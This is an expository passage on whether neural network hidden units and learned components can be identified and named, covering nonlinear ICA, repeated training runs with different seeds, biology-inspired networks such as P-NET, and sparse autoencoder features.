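The colours of a leaf are unlikely to be weighted sums of the nutrients in the soil. Nonlinear ICA therefore allows x = F(s), where F is any smooth, invertible function, and keeps the assumption that the sources are independent. These assumptions are far too weak to identify the sources. Georges Darmois gave the key construction showing this in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalized it in 1999. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) presents it as a procedure that works on any data with a density.

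1. Replace each value of the first recorded variable with its percentile, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. Call the result y₁. It is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. For the second variable, compare each record only with records that have the same y₁. Let y₂ be the fraction of them whose second value is no larger, so that y₂ = P(x₂ ≤ the observed value | y₁).
3. Whatever y₁ is, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. So y₁ gives no information about y₂, and the two are independent.
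4. For a third variable, compare only records that agree on both y₁ and y₂, and continue in this way.

The recipe does not use the true sources. Its first component is the first recorded variable on a different scale. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that anyone relying on independence alone could therefore call any recorded variable a source. Mixing the variables before step 1 gives another set of independent components.

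Suppose that nitrogen n and phosphorus p in a plot are independent, that each is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that together they determine the colours of the leaves through some invertible function. Apply the recipe to the total t = n + p first and to n second. When the total is at most 1, nitrogen can lie anywhere between 0 and t, and the result is

y₁ = t²/2 and y₂ = n/t.

A similar formula covers larger totals. A plot with n = 0.2 and p = 0.6 has y₁ = 0.32 and y₂ = 0.25. Raising only the nitrogen to 0.4 changes y₁ to 0.50 and y₂ to 0.40. Two researchers could model the same photographs equally well, with one naming the hidden units "nitrogen" and "phosphorus" and the other naming them "total nutrients" and "nitrogen share". The units are independent and evenly spread in both models.

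Assuming that the sources are non-Gaussian doesn't help here, because once a variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a further function can give it any distribution, including that of a true source. Zhang and Chan (2008) describe a shorter construction with the same problem, which transforms each source to be Gaussian and then rotates the transformed sources. The resulting variables are independent of each other, but they are mixtures of the sources. The rotation problem of factor analysis therefore arises again, regardless of the sources' original distributions.

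### A test on 12,000 models

An impossibility result for arbitrary functions might not matter in practice, because training may favour the right solution anyway. Disentanglement researchers had relied on training to do this. They train networks called variational autoencoders, in which an encoder turns each picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the list. During training, a penalty pushes these lists towards a simple distribution, usually independent bell curves. Stronger or altered penalties are supposed to make each hidden unit follow one cause, such as an object's size or position.

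Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) first made the theory more precise in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that when two or more independent causes have a joint density, infinitely many invertible functions preserve their joint distribution while making every new variable depend on every old one almost everywhere. The function from nitrogen and phosphorus to total and share is one example. An encoder trained only on pictures may match one of the two sets of causes, but it can't match both.

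They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts, on seven sets of pictures whose true causes were known. On average, the method explained 37% of the variation in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. In many cases, a model with a poor setting scored higher than one with a good setting because its random start was better.

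Users can't reliably recognize the lucky starts, because the quantities they can compute without knowing the true causes, such as the error in rebuilding the pictures, showed no consistent relation to the scores. Locatello and colleagues also tried choosing settings on pictures with known causes. On the same pictures and with the same score, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on different pictures, and to 54.9% when the score was also different. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores don't always agree on what counts as disentangled.

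These six methods were tested on fairly simple pictures, and a different built-in preference might do better. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja's textbook reports an encouraging case. Eight known sources passed through a random network with 30 hidden units, which produced 20 noisy signals. The analysts then fitted another network to these signals by a method that favours simple explanations. Linear ICA alone had recovered the sources with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.7 decibels, so the error was almost as strong as the signal. The fitted network reached 17.3 decibels, with a signal more than 50 times as strong as the error. But the analysts had told the program how many sources to look for, and they knew it had succeeded because they could compare the result with the true sources. A researcher with photographs of leaves would need outside information to set the number of sources or to check the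 result.

### Data from several known conditions

The recipe for false sources treats all records as draws from one fixed distribution. Suppose instead that the photographs come from several regions and the researcher knows the region of each. The causes must now be independent within every region, and the function F must be the same in all regions. False sources often fail this test. For example, in a region where nitrogen is scarce but phosphorus isn't, the total and the nitrogen share will generally be dependent.

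Khemakhem and colleagues built a variational autoencoder on this idea, known as iVAE, in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). They call the known condition an auxiliary variable, u. It can be a region, a point in time, the recent history of a signal, or a second kind of recording, such as the sound that goes with a video. In a basic version, the model assumes that F is invertible and the same for every u, that the causes are independent once u is known, and that each cause has a density of the form

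log p(sᵢ | u) = bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(u)qᵢ(sᵢ) + a constant for each u.

Only λᵢ changes with the condition. There must also be at least one more condition than causes, and the λᵢ must not all change in the same way.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof for this case. They compare the log density of the same photograph in region 1 and in region 0. The part that depends on how F stretches or squeezes the space of causes cancels, because F is the same in both regions. This leaves a weighted sum of the qᵢ(sᵢ), with weights λᵢ(1) − λᵢ(0). With two causes, three regions give two such equations, which determine the qᵢ(sᵢ) up to a linear mixture as long as one equation isn't a multiple of the other. If the causes are also independent across all regions taken together, linear ICA can undo this mixture. Khemakhem and colleagues replace that independence condition with some technical ones.

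For example, let two Gaussian causes have mean 0 and variances of 1 and 1 in the first region, 4 and 1 in the second, and 1 and 4 in the third. The three clouds of points are a circle and two ellipses that point in different directions, so a rotation that keeps the causes independent in the circle would make them dependent in the ellipses. If the variances were instead 1 and 1, 4 and 4, and 9 and 9, all three clouds would be round, and no number of photographs would determine the rotation.

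Even in the favourable case, the theorem gives qᵢ(sᵢ) rather than sᵢ. When only the variance changes, qᵢ is the square function, so a plot 2 units above the average gets the same value as one 2 units below it. So a researcher could name such a unit "distance from average nitrogen" but not "nitrogen".

A time series can supply the extra information without labels, if we assume that each source depends on its own past but is independent of the past and present of every other source. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, if the dependence on the past is strong enough and sufficiently non-Gaussian, the sources are identifiable up to their order and a rising or falling function of each. Since eᵐ is a rising function of m, this would still not distinguish the two in the wilting network.

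A researcher can easily check whether the photographs differ between regions and whether the recovered components are independent in each region. Regions beyond the minimum number allow a stricter test, because the researcher can fit the model on some of them and check whether its components stay independent in the others. With time series, the same test applies across delays. If rain washes nitrogen out of the soil a week later, last week's rain will be related to this week's nitrogen, and the assumption of independence is false.

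It's harder to check that F is the same everywhere. If the leaves in one region look yellower, there may be less nitrogen there, or the local variety may turn yellow at a higher nitrogen level. Photographing a standard colour card in each region would rule out a difference between cameras, but ruling out a difference between plants requires measuring the nitrogen in some of the plots.

### Restricting the function

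*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* includes a proof that models without an auxiliary variable are not identifiable. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* that some of these models are identifiable. The two results are compatible because the first allows F to bend in any way, while the second requires F to be piecewise affine, meaning that it consists of flat pieces, like the function of a ReLU network.

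They also assume that the hidden causes follow a mixture of Gaussians, so their values form one or more bell-shaped clusters. Nobody has to know how many clusters there are or which cluster each record belongs to. Finally, around at least one point, each observation under F must have only one possible set of causes, and observations with infinitely many possible sets must have probability zero in a suitable sense. The function |z| breaks the first of these conditions. Clusters centred at −2, −1 and 3 give the same data after |z| as equally wide clusters at −2, 1 and 3, although no change of scale and zero point turns one set of clusters into the other.

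Under these assumptions, the data determine the distribution of the causes up to an affine transformation, which can stretch, shift, rotate and mix them. This leaves much less ambiguity than arbitrary curved functions would, but the mixing still prevents us from naming single units. To remove it, Kivva and colleagues also assume that the causes are independent within each cluster and that, for some pair of clusters, the ratio of the variances is different for every cause. The data then determine the causes except for their order, scale and zero point. The extra condition works as in the example of the circle and the ellipses, except that the model has to infer the clusters. If F is also continuous and never gives the same observation for two different sets of causes, the data determine F up to the corresponding transformation of the causes.

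An ordinary variational autoencoder has a single round cluster. Kivva and colleagues note that, with a suitable ReLU decoder, it is identifiable up to a rotation or reflection. The decoder's flat pieces therefore rule out curved alternatives, such as total and share, but don't solve the psychologist's old problem of choosing between "verbal ability" and "general ability".

Both main assumptions are needed. Any two Gaussian mixtures can produce the same data if F may be any function, and so can almost any two invertible piecewise affine functions if the causes may have any distribution. A researcher can see clusters in the data, but can't tell whether the hidden clusters are Gaussian without knowing how F bends, and F is unobserved. More data won't help much, because a piecewise affine function with enough pieces can approximate any smooth curve as closely as needed. Kivva and colleagues warn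 that people choose ReLU networks because they are convenient for fitting data, and that the piecewise affine assumption may not describe the real process.

Other restrictions come from knowledge of the instruments. If each sensor receives a linear mixture of the sources and then distorts it by its own nonlinear function, the sources are usually identifiable up to order, sign and scale, as the textbook explains. An engineer can test a sensor for such distortion in the lab, but that test doesn't show whether the sources mixed linearly before they reached the sensor.

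### Changing one cause at a time

Experiments can provide information that passive records lack. In the example of the four tests, if a language course raises verbal ability by 1 and leaves numerical ability alone, average scores rise by 0.8 in vocabulary and reading and by 0.2 in arithmetic and geometry, which are the loadings in the first column of the table. A course that raised only general ability would raise all four scores by 0.71. So if we know that a course changed only one factor, its effect fixes the rotation, apart from order and sign. It doesn't fix the scale of the intervention, because half as large a change in the same factor would produce gains of 0.4 and 0.1.

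Part of this assumption is testable. Any change in the two factors moves vocabulary and reading equally, and arithmetic and geometry equally, so if only the vocabulary score rises, the teacher has probably drilled the words in the test. Once the first course has fixed one factor, the other must have loadings in the ratio 1:1:4:4, so if the second course changes only the other factor, it should move arithmetic four times as far as vocabulary.

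However, saying that the language course changed one factor means nothing until someone chooses the factors. In the rotated description, the same course raised general ability by 0.71 and verbal talent by 0.71. The scores are identical in both descriptions, so we need knowledge of the course, or a direct measurement of what it changed, to claim that it acted on a single cause.

When the function F is curved, an experiment can serve as one value of the auxiliary variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues make this connection by allowing the conditions to be different interventions. The iVAE requirements still apply, so there must be enough experiments, and they must change the causes in sufficiently different ways. The researcher needs to know which experiment each record came from, but doesn't need to know which cause that experiment changed.

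Causes may also affect one another, as when verbal ability helps people learn arithmetic. The goal of causal representation learning is to recover the hidden variables and the arrows between them. Arrows are hard to recover even between two measured variables. If both are Gaussian with variance 1, the equation x₂ = bx₁ + e fits exactly as well as x₁ = bx₂ + e, with the same b. If the variables are linearly related and non-Gaussian, the leftover term e is independent of the supposed cause only when the arrow points the right way, so the direction can be identified. When the variables are hidden, arrows between them violate the independence assumption that made them identifiable. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe an extension that allows hidden variables to depend on one another, provided that this dependence stays the same in all conditions. An intervention that cuts an arrow between two hidden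 variables would change that dependence.

### Few connections

Another approach assumes that each cause affects only a few of the recorded variables. The identifiable autoencoder that Moran and colleagues published in 2021 makes this assumption and also relies on anchor features, which are recorded variables that depend on a single cause. If vocabulary depends only on one factor and arithmetic only on the other, the table of loadings has a zero in each of these two rows. A rotation by 45 degrees would make both entries nonzero, so the assumption rules it out. The order, sign and scale of the factors remain undetermined, as in ICA.

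The scores alone cannot show which loadings are zero. In the example, all the loadings were above zero, but another model gives the same covariances. In that model, vocabulary and reading load only on one factor, arithmetic and geometry load only on the other, each loading is 0.82, and the two factors have a correlation of 0.47. One psychologist would conclude that every test draws on two unrelated abilities, and another that each test draws on one of two related abilities. The first assumes uncorrelated factors and the second assumes sparse connections, and with Gaussian scores no amount of data can show which assumption is right.

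Sparsity can also apply to changes. In cell biology, *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) assumes that a change of conditions alters only a few of the hidden mechanisms. The researcher would then prefer whichever hidden layer fits the data with the fewest units changing in each experiment.

A biologist can count how many recovered units respond to each drug. If many units responded to every drug, that would be evidence against the assumption. Finding that few respond is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the result depends on which experiments were chosen, and the assumption favors hidden variables that those experiments happen to change separately. For example, if a school offers one course in language and one in mathematics, "verbal" and "numerical" give the sparsest description of the effects. If it instead offers longer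 lessons in all subjects and a choice between language and mathematics, "general" and "verbal rather than numerical" may give a sparser description.

### From a component to a name

Even if every assumption holds and the fit is perfect, the researcher has only a list of columns, perhaps headed "component 1" to "component 10", each determined up to a stated transformation. The model is structurally identifiable, but the mathematics does not determine what to call the components.

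In their textbook, Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja report a case of this kind from a paper mill. They had 30 series of sensor readings from a pulp process, each 2,480 steps long. A nonlinear model with 10 hidden components explained the readings as well as a linear model with 21, and it reproduced many of the original series very well. They write that the components may have a physical meaning, but that this needs further study. An engineer would have to compare the components with something the sensors didn't record, such as the composition of the wood or a log of valve settings.

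The amount of outside information needed to name a component depends on which transformations the theorem leaves undetermined. If the components are exact apart from order, sign, scale and zero point, and the nitrogen measurements are free of error, two measured plots are still not enough to find the nitrogen component. A straight line passes through any two points, so every component that differs between the two plots could be converted to match them. A third plot will usually rule out all but one. If the theorem leaves an affine mixture of ten components, the conversion has ten weights and a constant, so at least eleven plots are needed to calculate it and a twelfth to begin testing it. If each component is known only up to a rising or falling function, a few plots are not enough, and the measurements have to cover the whole range from poor soil to rich.

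Real measurements have errors, and so do fitted components, since training may stop well short of the perfect fit that the theorems assume. Hyvärinen and colleagues know of no analysis, apart from simulations, of how precise nonlinear ICA's estimates are with limited data. They also concede that the components deep networks find are often very hard to interpret, and suggest that they may be more useful as inputs to other tasks, such as diagnosing a disease from a component whose meaning is unknown.

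## Retraining the network and comparing its hidden units

Theorems about a perfect fit leave open how much a trained network's hidden units depend on chance. An engineer can test this directly by retraining the network with the same data, architecture and training procedure but a different random seed. The seed is the number from which the program generates the starting weights and the order of the records.

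If the second network forecasts wilting just as well but has no unit like the first network's "soil moisture" unit, the name applies at most to the first network.

### Matching the units of two runs

The engineer feeds the same inputs to both networks and records the activations of the chosen layer. Because the order of the units is arbitrary, a program first looks for the pairing of units that makes the two sets of activations as similar as possible, reversing the sign of a unit's activations where that improves the match. The engineer can then report the correlation within each pair, or the average distance between the two networks' activations for the same input.

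Other comparisons rotate the whole layer, or apply any linear map to it, before measuring the distance. If the units match one to one, both units in a pair can have the same name. If the layers match only after a linear map, a weighted sum of the second layer's units can still express anything that a weighted sum of the first layer's units can. But a single unit might represent "soil moisture" in one network, while a combination of forty units represents it in the other.

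A more flexible comparison is also more likely to show agreement where there is none. With 100 units in each layer, a linear map has 100 adjustable weights for each unit it predicts, so on 100 inputs it can usually reproduce the activations of an unrelated layer. The engineer therefore has to fit the map on some inputs and measure the distance on others.

### Equal probabilities and the last hidden layer

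For one layer, mathematics predicts how far two runs should agree. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider networks that give a probability for each possible label. Let h(x) be the activations of the last hidden layer, and let w(y) be the output weights of label y. The network multiplies each activation by the corresponding weight and adds the products, which gives the score w(y)·h(x). It then turns the scores into probabilities:

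p(y | x) = exp(w(y)·h(x)) / Σ exp(w(y′)·h(x)),

where the sum runs over all labels. A language model that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) has the same form, with tokens as labels.

By the theorem, if two such networks always give the same probabilities and the labels are varied enough, an invertible linear map turns one network's last hidden layer into the other's. The proof has four steps.

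1. Divide the probability of label A by that of label B. The sums cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (w(A) − w(B))·h(x).
2. Two networks with the same probabilities have the same ratios, so (w₁(A) − w₁(B))·h₁(x) = (w₂(A) − w₂(B))·h₂(x).
3. If the layer has M units, write this equation for M pairs of labels and stack the weight differences as the rows of two square matrices. This gives W₁h₁(x) = W₂h₂(x).
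4. If both matrices are invertible, h₂(x) = W₂⁻¹W₁h₁(x). The matrix W₂⁻¹W₁ doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map works for every input.

Suppose a network with two units in its last hidden layer sorts plots into healthy, thirsty and wilted, with output weights (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first unit's activation is then the log ratio of thirsty to healthy, and the second's is the log ratio of wilted to healthy. A second network with output weights (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1) gives the same probabilities if its units' activations are half the sum and half the difference of the first network's. For a plot with activations 3 and 1 in the first network, the second has 2 and 1, and both networks have log ratios of 3 and 1. A biologist might call the first pair of units "thirst" and "wilting" and the second pair "overall stress" and "thirst rather than wilting". Retraining therefore leaves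 open the same choice as rotating the factors of a test, and it also allows stretching.

The proof requires M independent differences between labels, and therefore at least M + 1 labels. A network that distinguishes only healthy from wilted plots has one difference, which determines one weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. If that layer has three units, its contents can otherwise differ between two runs that give identical forecasts. The theorem covers a network that recognizes the ten digits only if its last hidden layer has at most nine units. Language models easily meet the requirement because they have far more tokens than units, and Roeder and colleagues count GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT among the models that their theorem covers. They also trained two small word models on the same text, each with two hidden units so that the results could be plotted. The two clouds of points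 looked different but nearly coincided after a linear map. In their larger experiments, agreement improved with more data, bigger networks and longer training.

According to Nelson and colleagues, Marconato and colleagues (2025) extended the theorem to networks whose last hidden layers have different numbers of units. The agreement then covers only a subspace that the two layers share.

### When the probabilities are only nearly equal

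Two real training runs never reach exactly the same probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee similar last hidden layers, as Nelson and colleagues report. This holds however small the difference between the two sets of probabilities is by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

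The network with the labels healthy, thirsty and wilted shows how this can happen. Suppose that one run gives a healthy plot a one in a million chance of being wilted, and another run gives it one in a billion. The divergence between these forecasts is about 0.000006, and no practical test of them would find a difference. But in a network with the first set of output weights, the activation of the second unit is the log ratio of wilted to healthy, which is −13.8 in the first run and −20.7 in the second. If the runs differ in this way for some plots and not for others, a linear map will generally not align their layers.

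Rare labels cause this problem because the divergence weights each label by its probability, while the hidden layer has to produce the logarithm of even the smallest probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance between models, which is small only when the last hidden layers are similar. An engineer who has compared only the accuracy or average error of two runs can't conclude that their hidden layers are similar, and has to compare the activations themselves.

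### Earlier layers

People often want to name units in the middle of a network, where Roeder and colleagues' proof doesn't apply. Nonlinear ICA gives guarantees for the last layer, but Hyvärinen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that whether these also hold for earlier layers was an open line of research. An earlier proof worked in the opposite direction, showing that in certain architectures identifiability carries forward from one layer to the next.

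Nelson and colleagues give an answer for a broad class of networks. Let h₁ and h₂ compute the same layer in two runs, and let g₁ and g₂ be the parts of the networks that follow it. If the outputs agree,

g₁(h₁(x)) = g₂(h₂(x)), so h₂(x) = T(h₁(x)), where T = g₂⁻¹g₁.

This T is the function that anyone could insert into a network without changing its outputs. In general, it can bend the layer in any way. Nelson and colleagues limit it by assuming that the later layers roughly preserve distances. If two inputs are close together in the hidden layer, the later layers multiply or divide the distance between them by at most 1 + L. Going forward through one network and backward through the other then changes a distance by a factor of at most (1 + L)² = 1 + 2L + L².

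A function that preserved every distance exactly would have to be a rigid motion, which means a rotation, reflection or shift. A theorem from 2001 shows that a function that nearly preserves distances is close to some rigid motion. From this Nelson and colleagues derive that, after the best rigid motion, the two hidden layers differ by at most

c × √(2L + L²) × Δ

for almost every input. Here Δ is the greatest distance between the activations of any two inputs in the layer, and c depends only on the number of units. Their formula for c gives about 2.5 for one unit and 18.8 for three.

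| Greatest stretching, 1 + L | √(2L + L²) | Bound for three units |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.14 | 2.7 Δ |
| 1.1 | 0.46 | 8.6 Δ |
| 2 | 1.73 | 33 Δ |

Even in the first row, where the later layers change distances by at most 1%, the permitted difference is larger than the whole layer. To guarantee agreement within a tenth of Δ for three units, L would have to be about 0.000014. So the formula shows which property of a network favours agreement, but it doesn't give an engineer a useful guarantee. Two runs may agree far better than the bound requires, but an engineer would have to measure their agreement to find out.

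The proof also assumes that the later layers never map two different sets of activations to the same output. Many classifiers violate this assumption, because a network can recognize digits without passing on the slant of the handwriting. Smaller output weights can also offset larger activations, so matching two runs of a classifier may require rescaling as well as a rigid motion. Nelson and colleagues include a scale factor in their experiments to allow for this.

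They tested the predicted trend on pictures of handwritten digits. Their autoencoders squeezed each picture into two numbers and rebuilt it from them. The activation function left positive numbers unchanged and multiplied negative ones by a constant α between 0 and 1, so α = 1 gave a linear network and α = 0 gave ReLU. With their chosen weight matrices, the three-layer decoder could stretch distances by at most 1/α³, which is 1.37 for α = 0.9 and 8 for α = 0.5. They trained 60 pairs of autoencoders from different random starts and discarded 11 in which the rebuilt pictures were poor. Paired autoencoders agreed better when their decoders distorted distances less, and the error was consistent with the theorem's square-root formula. They also agreed when neither rebuilt the pictures perfectly, so agreement didn't depend on a good model of the digits.

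### Choosing the same axes in every run

A rotation is still enough to make the name given to a single unit wrong. To remove the rotation, Nelson and colleagues apply linear ICA to each run's activations separately. Rescaling the layer leaves only a rotation to find, and ICA picks the one that makes the distributions of the components as far as possible from bell curves. If the two layers contain nearly the same cloud of points in different orientations, ICA should find nearly the same axes in both, apart from order and sign.

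ICA is in effect a rule for fixing the gauge here, which is a more modest use than recovering hidden causes. It works because both runs apply the same rule to the same data. The components don't have to be independent, provided that one rotation clearly scores better than those near it and that equally good rotations differ only in the order and sign of the components.

Nelson and colleagues then compared published networks in pairs. These included Pythia-160M, a small language model that its developers trained repeatedly with different seeds; ResNet-18, which classifies pictures; and a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing parts of its input. The table shows the average distance between the two networks' activations for the same input, divided by the greatest distance between any two inputs.

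| Pair | Units matched one to one | After ICA | After a rigid motion and scaling | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, last hidden layer | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18, last hidden layer | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

Nelson and colleagues describe the linear agreement between the language models as excellent. However, the masked autoencoders' errors are about a third as large, and the table includes no pair of unrelated networks to show what a bad score would be. Nelson and colleagues also measured the distances on the networks' training data, which favours agreement. The Pythia and ResNet results are for the last hidden layer, so they test Roeder and colleagues' theorem more than the new one.

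The first two columns matter most for naming single units. In Pythia's last hidden layer, matching the units one to one leaves an error of 0.219, and ICA closes only a quarter of the gap between that error and the error left by the best rigid motion. For the first pair of masked autoencoders, ICA closes 59% of the corresponding gap. An engineer who named Pythia's units in one run would therefore have little reason to expect the same units in the next run.

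### Units that have names before training

Biologists can avoid the matching problem by naming every hidden unit, usually called a node, after a gene or a pathway (a group of molecules that work together in the cell) before training begins. Each node receives connections only from the genes or smaller pathways that a public database assigns to it. The node for a given pathway is therefore in the same place in every run, and swapping it with another would give it the wrong connections. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, found 86 papers on these "visible" networks, more than half of them about cancer.

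The wiring determines what information can reach a node, but not what the node computes from it. In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) examined how much this leaves the interpretation of nodes open in P-NET, a prominent biology-inspired network. P-NET has nodes for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways in six layers. Its developers trained it on genetic data from 1,013 men with prostate cancer to predict whether the cancer had spread. They then gave each node an importance score, an estimate of how much it contributes to the prediction, and used the highest scores to select genes and pathways of interest.

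These scores measure how the network uses a node, not the node's activation. Two runs could compute the same value at a node but use it differently, or give the node equal importance while it computes different things. Comparing the scores therefore provides no evidence that the node's value follows the activity of the gene it is named after.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET 50 times with new random seeds. The new networks predicted about as well as the original, so there was no reason to prefer the published one. Many nodes kept similar scores, but a considerable number did not. In the fifth and sixth layers, the published network's most important node ranked second in the new runs. Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose that many inputs carry overlapping information, and the random initialization determines which of them a network relies on.

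DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. The correlation between the node scores of two runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At −0.98, the nodes that scored highest in one run scored lowest in the other, though both runs used the same 500 training compounds. Someone with only one run couldn't have known whether its ranking was typical. Esser-Skala and Fortelny recommend averaging the scores over many runs, but they found repeated training runs for only one of the 25 published models they surveyed.

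### Scores that come from the wiring

Averaging removes the chance effects of a single run, but not errors common to all the runs. Esser-Skala and Fortelny suspected that the network's wiring would cause such an error. Some genes belong to many pathways, and some pathways receive input from many genes, so their nodes could gain importance from their position alone.

They built two kinds of artificial data to test this. In the first, they made every gene predict the outcome perfectly by marking all the genes as mutated and duplicated in every patient whose cancer had spread, and as normal in everyone else. Because no gene was more informative than another, all differences between scores had to come from the wiring. The scores still differed clearly, and the differences were reproducible from run to run. The highest scores in the real data were well above those in the artificial data, but lower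 down the ranking, many nodes scored no higher with the real data than with the artificial.

The second kind kept the real genetic data but assigned the outcomes at random. As expected, the retrained networks did no better than chance on new patients. Yet the node scores were again reproducible, and on a similar scale to the original ones. Across all layers, their correlation with the original scores was 0.48, compared with 0.25 for the data in which every gene was perfectly informative.

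Nodes tended to score highly if many other nodes could send them information, directly or through other nodes, or if many of the shortest paths through the network passed through them. P-NET's developers had already adjusted the scores for the number of direct connections, but that adjustment doesn't account for longer paths.

Esser-Skala and Fortelny then subtracted each node's average score under random outcomes from its average score under the real ones. The androgen receptor gene, AR, kept a strongly positive score, which fits its known role in prostate cancer, and so did MDM4, for which P-NET's developers had experimental support. The score of TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, became negative because its average score was higher under random outcomes. P-NET's high score for TP53 is therefore not evidence that the gene plays a part in the spread of the disease, though the negative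 score doesn't rule this out.

A further test used data from lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer. Before the correction, the node scores for any two of these cancers had correlations between 0.55 and 0.83, which might suggest mechanisms that all cancers share. After it, the correlations lay between −0.02 and 0.47. A simple calculation shows how removing the effect of the wiring can produce such a drop. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part due to the wiring, which is the same for every cancer, and a part specific to the cancer. If the wiring part has a variance of 3 and the specific part a variance of 1, the scores for two cancers with nothing else in common will have a correlation of 3/4. Removing the wiring part reduces the correlation to 0.

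However, subtracting one noisy score from another would also lower the correlations, although averaging over 51 runs should keep this effect small. The correction also assumes that the wiring adds the same amount whether or not there is something to learn. This is doubtful because the same nodes received different scores on the two sets of artificial data. The support for AR is stronger because it also comes from laboratory and clinical research independent of P-NET.

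### Newer networks with named nodes

Later work has adopted repeated training more often than the controls. Selby and colleagues describe DeepBINN, a 2024 network with a small subnetwork for each pathway. Its developers train it from several random starts, rank the pathways each time, and look for those that keep a high rank. This guards against pathways that rank high by chance in one run. But P-NET's scores were reproducible even with random outcomes, so a consistently high rank may still reflect the network's wiring. Other developers remove redundant nodes, or switch off random nodes during training to discourage the network from relying on one of several overlapping pathways. Some also force weights to be positive, so that a node can't reverse its direction between runs.

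Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, compared the nodes' values with the quantities the nodes were named after. Their first test used a simulation of how plants branch, in which 1,600 genes affect three hormones and the supply of sucrose, and these four determine when a bud starts to grow. The network had a part for each of the four, wired to the correct genes. In the version discussed here, it learned only from the times when buds started to grow, without measurements of the hormones or sucrose.

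On simulated plants that the network had not seen, the size of the correlation between a node and its quantity was 0.93 for sucrose, 0.88 for auxin and 0.87 for cytokinin, but only 0.15 for strigolactone. Even the correlation of 0.88 means that a straight-line relation with auxin leaves nearly a quarter of the node's variation unexplained. The size of the correlations stayed stable from one random seed to the next, but their sign changed at random. This would be expected if the wiring prevents nodes from swapping places but does not fix whether a node's value rises or falls with its quantity. Kontolati and colleagues therefore do not treat the values as biological measurements.

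The network fails to recover strigolactone because, in the simulation, this hormone is usually at a level where further changes hardly affect the bud, so the growth times contain little information about it. If strigolactone's correlation is as stable across runs as the others, every run produces a node called "strigolactone" that barely follows the hormone, and comparing the runs wouldn't reveal the problem.

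The simulation also overstates how well the method works, because the network received a correct list of which genes affect which hormone. In their second test, Kontolati and colleagues used field data from 693 lines of maize and had to infer the network's connections from the data. They trained the network to predict flowering time from genetic markers, then compared its gene nodes with each gene's measured activity. Many influential nodes correlated moderately or strongly with the activity of their genes. But the node for *zap1*, which had the second-largest effect on the prediction, correlated poorly. Either the node computes something else, or the measurement missed the tissue or the time at which the gene matters. In both cases, the node's influence on the prediction is not enough to justify naming it after the gene.

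### Features from sparse autoencoders

In language models, researchers often name features extracted by a sparse autoencoder instead of the model's own units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers name each feature after what the texts that activate it have in common. Because the autoencoder has its own random starting weights, retraining it can change the features even when the language model stays the same.

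In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations learned different sets of features, even though they differed only in their random seed.

Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can produce different sets of features that are both accurate. Suppose a language model's activations record the season and the amount of rain, and the autoencoder has room for only two features about rain. One run might learn "rain in spring" and "rain in autumn", and another "light rain" and "heavy rain". Each feature responds to the texts its name describes, so a researcher who examined only one run would find nothing wrong with the names. But the researcher would be wrong to conclude from the first run that the language model itself divides rain by season. Someone who wants to make that claim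 could train several sparse autoencoders and keep only the features that recur, though a bias in the training method could also make a feature recur.

### Agreement on the wrong quantity

Repeated runs use the same data, architecture and training procedure, and any of these can cause the same mistake in every run. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Take the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), which lie on y = x². The line with the smallest squared error is y = 3x − 1, and every correct program will find it. Every run therefore gives a slope of 3, but y rises by 1 between the first two points and by 5 between the last two. The slope is statistically identifiable, but it describes the best line rather than the process that produced the data.

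The same error can occur with a real architecture. When P-NET was trained on random outcomes, the networks agreed on which genes were important for prediction, even though none of the genes could predict those outcomes.

Nelson and colleagues have to add assumptions about the world to get from consistent units to correct ones. They prove that an autoencoder followed by ICA nearly recovers the true causes of the data if the autoencoder rebuilds the data perfectly, the causes are independent and not Gaussian, and the process that turns causes into data roughly preserves distances. A picture of a white square that slides sideways meets the last requirement, because a small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. If the square can also grow, the same sideways step changes more pixels when the square is large, so the process preserves distances only roughly.

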